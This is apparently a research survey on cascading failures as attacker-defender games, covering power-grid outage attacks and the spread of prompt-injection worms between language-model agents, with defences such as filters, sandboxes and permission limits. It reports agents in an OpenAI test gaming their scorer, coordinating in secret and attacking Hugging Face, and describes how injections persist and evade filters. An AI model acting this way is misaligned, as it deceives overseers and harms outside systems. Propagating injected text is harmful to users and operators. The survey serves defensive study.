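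Diminishing returns fail because the remaining lines can take over a removed line's flow. Suppose lines A, B and C together carry 90 MW and each has a limit of 50 MW. Removing any one of them causes no loss, since the other two carry 45 MW each. Removing a second puts all 90 MW on the last line, which trips, so the second removal adds 90 MW to the loss even though the first added nothing.

This invalidates the guarantee for greedy attackers. If the power station also supplies two villages with 1 MW each over separate lines, a greedy attacker with two removals cuts off the villages, for a loss of 2 MW, and misses the pair that would black out the city. A defender who tests the grid against a greedy attacker would wrongly conclude it is safe. The cutting planes of Tanınmış and Sinnl also fail. If the defender hardens A and C, the attacker can remove B but can't cause a blackout, yet the basic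 cut for the pair {A, B} still implies a loss of at least 90 MW.

### Finding small sets of damaging outages

Grid operators routinely check that they can still meet all demand after any single component fails. Checking every pair or triple of failures quickly becomes impractical, and an attacker may be able to cause several outages at once. Bienstock and Verma look for the smallest number of line outages that would leave the operator unable to serve a given share of demand, however it responds. Unlike Salmeron and colleagues, they let the operator switch generators off, which matters because a running generator has a minimum output that the grid may be unable to deliver after an attack.

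An attack can succeed in three ways. It can leave too little line capacity between the generators and the customers. It can trap more power in one area than the area can use or export. It can also leave enough capacity overall but still overload a line, because physical laws determine how power divides among the lines, as in the three-line example.

The algorithm alternates between two integer programs. The attacker's program finds the smallest attack not yet ruled out, and the operator's program searches for a combination of generators that survives it. If there is one, the algorithm adds inequalities that rule out this attack, and often many others, and repeats the process. If there is none, the attack is the smallest that succeeds.

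On a benchmark network with 118 nodes and 186 lines, an attack on two lines was enough to push the demand served below 92 per cent, on three lines below 88 per cent, and on four lines below 84 per cent. No attack on four or fewer lines could push it below 80 per cent. The search that found the four-line attack took under two hours, although there are about 48 million sets of four lines. On an artificial network with 204 lines, the longest search took more than three days.

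The number of generators affected run time less than the network's layout did, but it also affected resilience. On a 49-node network with four generators, three outages could cut the demand served to below 84 per cent. When the same total capacity was divided among eight generators, the attacker needed five outages. Bienstock and Verma chose the line limits to make the problems difficult for their algorithm, so these percentages are weak evidence about real grids.

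Their second model is closer to a cascade. Generation and demand are fixed, and the attacker has a budget for increasing the reactance of lines, which pushes power onto others. The attacker tries to make some line's flow as large as possible relative to its limit. This model handled networks of up to 1,368 lines, although the largest took 10 to 18 hours and the method may stop at a local optimum. The attacks concentrated on a few lines but also changed many others slightly. These small changes added to the overload in one test, where the full attack pushed a line to 2.15 times its limit, whereas removing only the three most heavily attacked lines gave 1.72. The model does not simulate the line trips that would follow an overload.

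### Learning a defence against overload cascades

*Mitigating Cascading Effects in Large Adversarial Graph Environments* (Cunningham and Tucker, 2024) simulates the rounds. The attacker and defender simultaneously choose two nodes each, and an attacked node fails unless the defender also chose it. The attacker's payoff is the share of nodes that have failed by the end.

They use two kinds of cascade. One is a threshold model with fixed thresholds. In the other, every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of such paths that pass through it. When a node fails, the paths through it are rerouted, and any node whose load then exceeds its capacity fails in the next round. The nodes that fail need not be connected to one another.

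With 1,000 nodes, each player can choose from 499,500 pairs of nodes, so the full payoff table would have about 250 billion entries. Cunningham and Tucker instead train a neural network to predict which nodes will fail. They simulate many small games in which both players choose from the same five nodes, and create extra training examples by combining failures from different games. Before using a combination, they check that it would not cause further failures.

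This check seems incomplete to me for overload cascades. A second removal can prevent failures, as removing the line to the town did, so the check does not show that every node in the combined list would still fail.

The next table compares the exploitability of the method with that of a simpler one that mixes two fixed strategies, choosing nodes at random and choosing the most important ones. Exploitability is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best responses, as a share of all nodes, so lower values are better.

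| Nodes | Two fixed strategies | Neural network trained on random examples | With small games | With small games and combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.111 | 0.0102 | 0.0069 | 0.0056 |
| 100 | 0.0715 | 0.0728 | 0.0675 | 0.0642 |
| 1,000 | 0.00588 | 0.00613 | 0.00604 | 0.00514 |

Only the full method beat the fixed strategies at every size. The improvement was large on 25 nodes, but solving the game directly took 8 to 10 minutes at that size, while the full method took more than 40. On 100 and 1,000 nodes, where solving the game directly was not feasible, the improvement was worth less than one node. Cunningham and Tucker estimated the best responses by training opponents, so the true exploitability may be higher.

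These results are only indirect evidence about blackouts. Power does not follow shortest paths, and Cunningham and Tucker do not say that their graphs represent power grids.

### Recorded blackouts and attacks

According to Bienstock and Verma, recent large blackouts began when an outside event, such as a storm, disabled only a few lines on a grid already under stress, and the damage then grew into a system collapse. A model in which the operator rebalances once cannot reproduce such a collapse. Round-by-round models can in principle, but the DC version leaves out voltage collapse and other instabilities, which Salmeron and colleagues list as future work.

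Salmeron, Brown, Bienstock and their co-authors ran all their grid experiments on benchmark or artificial networks. These experiments show which defence is best within a model, but not whether the model would have predicted an actual blackout.

Equipment destroyed in a physical attack can take weeks to replace. Cunningham and Tucker cite a 2022 attack on two substations in North Carolina that left more than 45,000 people without power. They call it a cascade but don't show that any undamaged equipment failed. If those customers all depended on the two substations, a model without a cascade could explain the outage, and hardening or spare equipment would be the natural defence. If the damage instead overloaded other parts of the grid, faster load shedding or more spare line capacity might also have helped.

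## How compromise spreads between language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model to process text or images and choose actions, which it carries out through tools such as email or a web browser. Compromise usually spreads between agents through text, whereas a blackout spreads when failed power lines push their load onto other lines. One agent's output is often another's input, so an instruction that one agent follows and repeats can reach the next.

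A language model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and other agents' messages together and can't reliably tell who wrote what. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They place instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, call the injection indirect if the instructions are in outside content that the agent retrieves, such as a web page. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

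An injection causes a cascade only if an agent passes the injected instructions on to other agents, in a message, a shared document, an image, a tool's output or a stored memory. A poisoned news article may mislead twenty agents that each read it, but this is not a cascade if nothing passes between them. Many designs let agents pass such instructions on. Of 15 academic trading systems that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined, 14 read news and 10 passed free text between agents.

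Harmful behaviour can also spread without an injection. An agent may make a mistake that others build on, or agents may recruit one another into something nobody asked them to do. Neither requires an outside attacker like the seeder in the games, who chooses where the spread starts.

### The demonstrations of 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an email assistant that retrieves related older messages before drafting a new one. A malicious email could enter the store of older messages, be retrieved when the assistant wrote to someone else, and be copied into the outgoing message along with private data. The recipient's assistant then stored it too. The study simulated ordinary correspondence with real emails from the Enron archive, and about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. IBM's *Self-replicating Morris II worm targets AI email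 assistants* lists the models tested as Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. Cohen and colleagues ran all their tests in a laboratory and did not attack any existing product. They also built a filter that detects worms by checking for similarity between the model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests, with false alarms on 1.5 per cent of harmless messages.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread the attack through an image instead of text. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, which processes both, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image and asked a question about it. The researchers put a manipulated image in the album of one of the 256 agents. By round 16, between 88 and 94 per cent of the agents had produced the harmful output at least once, and by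 round 24 nearly all had. Ordinary text injections infected no agents.

They also simulated a million agents, nearly all of which were infected before round 32. To save computation, that run started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one.

If c is the share of agents that carry the image, β the probability that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the probability that a carrier loses it in a given round, then

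$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c.$$

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of agents carrying the infection settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the infection dies out. The factor of 2 appears because a carrier asks the question only half the time. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, half the agents end up as carriers, and raising γ to 0.4 ends the outbreak. In the experiments, agents recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of the album. In one test, shrinking the album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents producing harmful output in round 16 from 78 to 54 per cent.

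This β is a per-contact infection probability. It stayed high even in some failed attacks, where the image kept spreading but the agents carrying it no longer behaved harmfully. Because the agents are paired at random, the experiment has no fixed network, and so no bottlenecks or hubs for a defender to protect.

*Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, showed in the same year that text can also spread. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), malicious instructions passed between models in a multi-agent system through direct messages.

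### Tests on a real agent platform

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations, rather than in a purpose-built simulation. They ran unmodified copies of the software on an isolated network. In the attack, the victim agent copies the attacker's text into a settings file that it reads each time it starts. It then carries out the attacker's command and passes the text on in later conversations. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps occurred.

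| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

The last column matters most for a cascade because it includes agents that repeated the text without carrying out the command. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the command but still infected other agents.

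Over all 2,250 trials, the success rate was 63 per cent. It was 82 per cent when the text arrived in an add-on package, 55 per cent in a direct message and 51 per cent through a web link. Zhang and colleagues also followed chains of up to five agents. The chance of success at each further step was 96 per cent for packages, 86 per cent for links and 74 per cent for direct messages, which became less effective as each model reworded them. In all 90 persistence tests, the text was still in the settings file after five restarts.

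An attack's persistence depends on how the agent stores what it has read. Yang and colleagues tested single agents that kept a memory between tasks. The attack succeeded about 77 per cent of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but no more than about 15 per cent when it stored condensed lessons.

Zhang and colleagues also compared defences on four of the five models. General written security rules lowered the success rate from 65 to 55 per cent, and rules that explicitly forbade changes to the settings lowered it to 37 per cent. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped all the attacker's commands, but the text still reached the settings file in 75 per cent of trials and spread further in 70 per cent, hardly less than without the restriction. Only a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a disposable environment and discards any changes to the settings, stopped the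 spread altogether. None of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had a sandbox switched on.

The researchers also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time there, compared with 91 per cent for the corresponding attack on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans new packages and loads their full instructions only when needed, which made infection harder but did not prevent it.

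Zhang and colleagues calculate that the worm could reach most of 40,000 agents if every infected agent meets five others per cycle and the laboratory success rates hold. Under these assumptions, even Kimi-K2.5 would initially infect 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle. The researchers expect slower spread in practice because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice the requests.

### Spread through shared files

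Agents can infect one another without exchanging messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants are connected only by the files their users share. An assistant reads an infected file, remembers the attacker's goal, and later writes it into an unrelated file that someone else's assistant reads.

The main tests used 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each and one infected file at the start.

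| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Probability of adoption per infected file read | Probability that a chain continues for another step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The main limit on the spread was the number of infected files in circulation. Depending on the model, only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that uninfected assistants read carried the attacker's goal.

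In larger tests, with 30 assistants and three infected files at the start, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Position in the network mattered, as the three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak, because an old file can reinfect the assistant.

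These rates are for a determined attacker with outside help. Infected assistants could contact an attacker-run service that kept the text intact, and strict limits on outbound connections would remove this help. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 runs on Grok 4.6, when the attack was getting past the first assistant only about 20 per cent of the time. They don't take this as evidence that Grok 4.6 is immune, since the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna had done about as badly at a similar stage.

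A classifier that screened new memories caught every infected memory from the main attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. As with the message filters discussed earlier, an attacker who knew about the classifier might be able to evade it by rewording the text.

### Turning these results into infection probabilities

A cascade game takes as input the probability that an infected agent infects a particular neighbour. The published rates don't all measure this, because the studies count different things as a contact. Cohen and colleagues count each email the model generates, and Zhang and colleagues count each encounter, which can include up to three attempts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts each time an uninfected assistant reads an infected file.

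The 0.69 chance that a reader adopts the goal applies only when the file contains the goal. Infected assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna wrote it into roughly a third of their files. Multiplying the two gives a probability of a little under a quarter that a file passed on will spread the goal. A modeller who used 0.69 for every file would overestimate the spread considerably.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates the factors. The expected number of agents of one type that an infected agent of another type infects is

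$$B=\lambda\,\tau\,d\,s\,p,$$

where λ is the number of contacts per unit of time and τ is how long the agent stays infectious. The other three factors are the probabilities that the message arrives (d), that it has its intended effect (s) and that the infection lasts (p).

Suppose an infected agent has five contacts a day for two days, half its messages arrive, 60 per cent of those work, and half of the resulting infections last. Each contact then has a 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 probability of causing a lasting infection, and the agent infects 1.5 others on average. If operators find and clean infected agents after one day, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak should die out. This calculation assumes that infected agents act independently, which is doubtful if many run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

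The probabilities also change as models and attackers improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, but that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to a new automated attacker. So a rate measured on one model with one attack may be out of date within months.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

One agent in a team may misread a number, and a second may use it in a report that a third relies on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models such error cascades and compares networks of different shapes. In one experiment, the researchers gave the agents a random codeword unrelated to their task and counted how many had picked it up after each round. Their propagation model could reproduce the broad course of the spread. But agents have little reason to reject a harmless codeword, so its rate of spread is a poor estimate of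 how fast a malicious instruction would spread.

An agent may also start behaving harmfully by itself. In the epidemic model of *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a normal session has a small probability p of going wrong at each ordinary decision. Over M independent decisions, the probability that this happens at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions is about 63 per cent. Failures may not be independent, however, and may cluster when agents share a model or prompt. A large enough group of agents can therefore produce a first failure without an attacker, and other sessions that read that session's output may then go wrong too.

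### Agents that recruited one another

Something like this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to the agents' messages and reasoning.

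OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they try to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board in a shared system for installing software. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and eventually about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it.

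The agents divided up the work of deceiving the program that scored the test. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked.

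This incident had no outside seeder, because no attacker chose the first agent or planted an instruction for it to spread. OpenAI attributes the incident to its own models, which were running with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents were inclined to cheat before they found the board, so contact with other agents mainly gave them information and allies rather than a new goal.

About 58 per cent of the agents on the board joined the attack. This is not an infection probability per contact, because it leaves out the agents that never found the board, and those that did could read many messages over several days. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they were often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the communication.

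### Outside the laboratory

The attack on Hugging Face reached another company's systems, but the agents were all part of OpenAI's tests. There is less evidence from agents in everyday use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report that found 506 posts with prompt injections on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, within 72 hours. People or agents posted these injections, but the count doesn't measure how many readers obeyed them or passed them on.

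According to the same paper, self-copying injections emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks. They spread into emails, files and Slack messages, but OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 prompt-injection incidents and classified three as worms. One of them, AgentHopper, was a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. None of these sources documents a self-copying injection that spread in everyday use between agents with unrelated owners, so the infection rates available for a game model all come from experiments.

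## Modelling compromised agents as a seeder-defender game

A group of language-model agents that read one another's output has most of the elements of a seeder-defender game. The modeller has to decide what counts as a node, an edge, a seed and a loss, and these choices determine which of the earlier methods still work.

### Translating the parts

Tools and memories have to be nodes along with agents, because a model with only agents can't represent reinfection from old files. An edge runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first writes. A worker's reports to a coordinator therefore create an edge from the worker to the coordinator, and the coordinator's assignments create an edge back.

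The possible seeds are the places where an outsider can write, such as an inbox, a web page or a shared file. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) sorts the message channels of a customer-service system by what an attacker needs to reach them. From most to least exposed, the channels carry messages that a customer shapes directly, reports based on records that users can edit, reports based on curated documents, and internal messages, which an attacker can reach only by compromising an agent or intercepting its traffic. In a ring of five agents, corrupting an internal channel changed the outcome about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 18 per cent for the two most exposed kinds of channel. Editable records did more damage than customer messages because other agents treated database reports as facts. In the game, internal seeds can use more of the seeder's budget.

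The payoff should measure harm instead of counting infected nodes, since an agent that can make payments is more dangerous than one that only summarises text. Let h_v be the harm that node v can do if infected, c(D) the cost of the function lost to protection D, and F(D) the seed sets still available to the seeder. The defender then solves

$$\min_D\ \Big[\,c(D)+\max_{S\in F(D)}\ \sum_v h_v(D)\,\Pr(v\text{ infected}\mid S,D)\Big].$$

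A stored file has h_v = 0 but can still pass on the infection. Adding up harm in this way preserves the seeder's diminishing returns under independent cascade, but they can disappear if harm requires a combination of agents. Suppose one agent can read secrets, another can send email, and no infection passes between them. Infecting either alone does no harm, but infecting both leaks the secrets, much as a blackout can require two line failures.

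Most protections have a counterpart in the earlier games:

- Isolating an agent is node removal. *SAIGuard* (2026) does this during operation by cutting off agents that it detects as harmful, along with their links.
- Cutting a channel is edge blocking. In an example from *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an optimised network stopped normal agents from reading adversarial ones but kept a workable structure among the rest.
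- Closing an entry point to outsiders is seed denial, because the agent behind it can still catch the infection from colleagues.
- Permission limits lower h_v. They may leave the spread unchanged, as when agents that could no longer run an attacker's commands still passed its text on.
- A filter multiplies the infection probability by its miss rate. *MAS-Guard* (2026) can check user inputs, tool results, tool calls and an agent's responses, so one agent may have several filters.
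- Monitoring leaves the infection probabilities alone until someone responds to an alarm.

Cryptographically signing messages stops an outsider from impersonating an agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that signing cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent in a six-agent system. But a compromised agent can still sign its own messages, so signing removes some seeds and forged edges but does not stop a cascade among genuine agents.

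### What existing work solves

Existing work covers parts of the seeder-defender game for language-model agents, but no published paper appears to solve the full game, in which the defender has a limited budget, the seeder responds to the defence, and infection spreads from agent to agent.

Some papers model a strategic attacker but no network of infected agents. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a conversation in which an attacker tries to make one model break its safety rules. In each round, the defender commits to a response and the attacker answers it. Steering the conversation elsewhere may avoid harm now but give the attacker an opening later, so the defender has to look several rounds ahead. The tree of possible conversations is too large to search completely, so the method explores a sample. *LLM-Stackelberg Games*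 (2025) studies one sender and one recipient of a deceptive email, each guided by a language model.

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a single agent against each other, so that each round targets the weaknesses left by the last. This lowered the attack success rate from 36 to 4 per cent, and the agent still completed 78 per cent of harmless tasks. In *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026), a controller chooses among the answers of three different models while an adversary tries to corrupt their shared context. No injection got past the controller in 500 turns. However, the three models answer the same question, and the adversary does not choose where on a network to start.

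Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose Stackelberg games for allocating audits of training data, reviewers and models. In the security games they build on, the payoff from an attack depends only on the chosen target and its protection, so attacks don't spread between targets. They also list unknown payoffs as an open problem. Zhu's (2025) survey, *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, describes how games between individual agents could form part of a larger workflow. This provides a framework for modelling the seeding problem but doesn't solve it.

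Other papers model the network but not a strategic seeder. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) scores the risk on each link as the recipient's susceptibility times its dependence on the sender, then adds up the links within a group of agents. The total counts only direct contacts, much like domination, and the paper models the adversary as a probability instead of a player who sees the defence.

Li and colleagues come closest to modelling the full game. Their systems have five to seven agents, and the attacker corrupts messages on a few channels to make the final decision wrong. The defender can monitor only some channels. Without seeing any attacks, it ranks the channels by combining each one's position in the network with the accuracy lost when the channel is removed or its messages are replaced with filler. In the customer-service system, detectors on the top 20 per cent of channels prevented 32.2 per cent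 of attacks, almost as many as detectors on every channel (34.0 per cent). Random placement prevented 14.0 per cent.

The attacker could then corrupt three channels, while the defender could protect two. One attacker knew only the ranking and attacked the top three. Another knew the defender's rule, and therefore which channels were protected unless the defender chose them at random.

| Channels protected | Success of attacker who knows the ranking | Success of attacker who knows the rule |
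|---|---|---|
| the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| two at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| two at random from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

Keeping the draw secret helps here, as in the earlier games with secret protection, but less than one might hope. The test covered three sparse networks and two models. One of the networks was a chain with only four channels, so choosing from the top four meant choosing from all of them. Li and colleagues compare a few rules and don't compute an equilibrium, so a better mixed strategy may exist. On networks this small, a double oracle algorithm could search for one.

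### A coordinator and nine workers

In an example with invented numbers, a coordinator exchanges messages with nine workers, and an infected agent infects each neighbour with probability 0.5. All ten agents are equally harmful if infected, and the attacker infects one of them. Every attack on the coordinator, including a direct one from outside, must pass a filter.

Without the filter, an infected coordinator infects 4.5 workers on average, for a total of 5.5 infected agents. An infected worker reaches the coordinator half the time, and the coordinator then infects half of the other eight, which gives 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 3.5. If the filter misses a share m of attacks, the two totals become

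$$\text{start at the coordinator: } 5.5m,\qquad \text{start at a worker: } 1+2.5m.$$

| Filter at the coordinator | Start at the coordinator | Start at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| misses 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| misses 90% | 4.95 | 3.25 |

With a miss rate of 20 per cent, the filter reduces the worst case from 5.5 to 1.5 and makes a worker the attacker's best starting point. A defender with budget left over might then protect the workers. But if the attacker learns to write text that the filter misses 90 per cent of the time, the worst case rises to 4.95 and the coordinator is again the best starting point, as it is whenever the miss rate m is above 1/3.

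The attacker may succeed through repeated attempts, without learning anything. If the filter judges each new version of a message independently and misses 20 per cent of them, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. To assess a filter, the defender therefore needs to know both its miss rate per message and how many attempts an attacker can make before something blocks the sender.

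### When the defender doesn't know the network or the probabilities

The example assumes that both players know every link. An attacker can often guess much of the network from what the system does. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) gives the example of a simulated software company, whose roles and workflow are easy to infer. The defender may know the intended links but miss others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* examined public setups for testing agents and found that one ran supposedly separate agents on a shared network by default. In a check without any language model, one environment could read a file that another was serving, until the reading environment's network access was switched off.

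A defence can fail if the defender misses some of the links between agents. In the example, isolating the coordinator seems to limit the damage to one worker. But if every pair of workers can also infect each other directly with probability 0.5, an attack on one worker infects about 8.9 of the nine on average. The Bayesian game of Tsai, Qian and colleagues can represent uncertainty about which links exist. Applying it would require logs of which messages enter each agent's input, and tests for channels that the logs miss.

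Infection probabilities also depend on what the attacker writes and on how the agents work together. *From Spark to Fire* estimated the probability that a planted codeword passes along a link in one round as 0.37 when all agents could exchange messages, 0.67 with a central agent and 0.92 in a layered arrangement. An estimate from one arrangement may therefore be wrong for another. An agent that holds the codeword also gets another chance to pass it on in every round, so these figures are not the one-time probabilities that the independent cascade uses.

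The detector game of Yu and colleagues is a suitable starting point for modelling the attacker's choice of text. Published defences against prompt injection generally do much worse when attackers adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptation raised the average success of the strongest attacks on one model from 22 to 42 per cent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that two defences that had held the success of fixed attacks to as little as 1 per cent let through over 95 per cent of adaptive ones. A defender who can't predict the filter's miss rate against adaptive attacks can plan for the worst value in a range, as Tang's monitoring game does for edge probabilities. That range has to come from tests in which the attacker sees the filter's decisions and has a realistic number of attempts.

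More links can also protect agents. In the customer-service tests of Li and colleagues, corrupting one channel succeeded about 35 per cent of the time in a chain but only 10 per cent when every agent could message every other, because agents could compare a false claim with other evidence. An infection model cannot represent this, because an extra link never reduces the spread. A threshold model can if it gives each message less weight when there are more of them. But agents that check facts may still obey an instruction, so the modeller would need separate measurements for false claims and malicious instructions.

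### Agents that share a model

Independent contacts are probably the least realistic assumption, because ten agents that run on the same model may all obey the same malicious text or all ignore it.

Suppose each text works on either every agent in the example or none, with probability 1/2 each. Starting at the coordinator still infects 5.5 agents on average, but the chance of infecting all ten rises to 1/2, from 1 in 512 with independent contacts. Starting at a worker now infects 5.5 agents on average, up from 3.5, because a text that works on the coordinator also works on all the remaining workers. An attacker with access to the same model can try texts in private, discard the failures and infect all ten agents every time.

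Correlated weaknesses make long chains more dangerous but repeated attempts less useful to the attacker. If two infected workers send the coordinator different texts, each with an independent 1/2 chance of working, at least one succeeds with probability 3/4. If they send the same text and the coordinator always treats it the same way, the second attempt adds nothing.

Running the coordinator on a different model from the workers may help. If each text works on each of the two models independently with probability 1/2, an attack that starts at a worker again infects 3.5 agents on average. But one text in four works on both models, so an attacker who can test texts needs to try only about four. Using different models provides strong protection only if few texts work on all of them.

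A game can include this correlation by drawing a text z first and then running the cascade with the probabilities for that text:

$$\text{spread}(S)=\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\text{spread}(S\mid z).$$

The seeder still has diminishing returns, because Kempe and colleagues' proof holds for any joint distribution of live edges. We can therefore still estimate the spread from sampled scenarios, provided all the edges in a scenario use the same text. The cuts for seed denial also remain valid. If the attacker chooses the text, the average over z becomes a maximum, as in the filter games.

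Estimating this model requires running the same texts against all the agents and recording which of them fail together, not just each agent's average success rate. Li and colleagues used one model for all the agents in each run, and every agent in *Cowpox* (2025) queried the same model, so neither set of experiments shows how much a mixture of models would help.

Agents can depend on one another even more directly. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single prompt contained the observations of several simulated robots. An injection into one robot's observations made its teammates carry out the attacker's actions in up to 100 per cent of runs. The injection affected only robots listed later in the prompt, so the order of the text determined the edges of the network. Giving each robot its own model instance would remove this route, but messages between the robots could create new routes.

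### Recovery, several owners and lost function

The independent cascade never cleans an infected agent. *From Spark to Fire* adds a probability δ that an agent recovers in each round, and gives a simple condition for early growth. If B is the matrix of infection probabilities per round, the infection tends to grow when the largest eigenvalue of B exceeds δ. In the coordinator example, with 0.5 now applying in every round, this eigenvalue is

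$$\sqrt{9\times 0.5\times 0.5m}=1.5\sqrt m.$$

With a miss rate of 20 per cent, the threshold for the recovery probability is 0.67, so the operator would have to clean more than two thirds of the infected agents in every round. With a miss rate of 90 per cent, the threshold is 1.42, which cannot be met because a probability cannot exceed 1. The condition ignores correlation between agents, so it is only a rough guide on such a small network.

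Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their worm. They project that cleaning 5 per cent of agents per cycle leaves about 95 per cent infected, even with the most resistant model they tested. The defender can also spread a cure, as *Cowpox* does among the image-sharing agents of Gu and colleagues, which makes the defence a rival cascade. A model with recovery needs data on how long agents stay infectious, how quickly operators notice the infection, and how often old files cause reinfection.

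The game also assumes a single defender, but agents from different companies may exchange messages. The models of decentralised investment by Aspnes, Acemoglu and their co-authors do not make this assumption. Using them would require knowing each owner's protection costs and losses, including the losses that an owner's agents cause to others.

The loss of function, c(D), is easier to measure, because a defender can run harmless tasks with and without a protection. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy on harmless tasks was 93.3 per cent with the detector on the best fifth of channels and 90.9 per cent with it on all of them. The detector game of Yu and colleagues includes this kind of loss directly. To weigh it against security, the defender also has to know how often attacks happen, which a worst-case game leaves out. In the coordinator example, isolating the coordinator prevents between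 0.5 and 3.95 more infections per attack than the filter does. If one task in 1,000 is attacked, that is at most about 0.004 infections per task. Few defenders would give up their coordinator for so small a reduction unless an infection was very harmful.

### Which advice survives different numbers

If all agents are equally harmful, the coordinator is the best place for a single filter in the example, whatever the infection probability and the miss rate. If links transmit with probability p > 0 and m is below 1, the worst case with the filter at the coordinator is

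$$\max\{\,m(1+9p),\ 1+pm(1+8p)\,\}.$$

With the same filter at a worker, the attacker can start at the coordinator and infect 1 + 8p + pm agents, which is always more. The difference is small at p = 0.5 and a miss rate of 90 per cent, where the attacker infects 5.45 agents instead of 4.95.

This advice fails when some agents can do more harm than others. Suppose one worker controls payments and can do 20 units of harm, while every other agent can do one. With a miss rate of 20 per cent, a filter at the coordinator leaves a worst case of 20.5 units, because the attacker can start at the payment worker. A filter at that worker reduces the worst case to 7 units. A defender should therefore map permissions as well as messages before deciding where to put a filter.

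Permission limits depend least on the unknown numbers. However the infection spreads, total harm can't exceed the sum of the harm each agent is able to do, so lowering agents' permissions lowers this ceiling. The limits must be enforced outside the model, where persuasive text can't change them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, but an output check written in ordinary code leaked none in 15,000 attacks. Many harmful actions are harder to define in code than the leak of a known secret, though.

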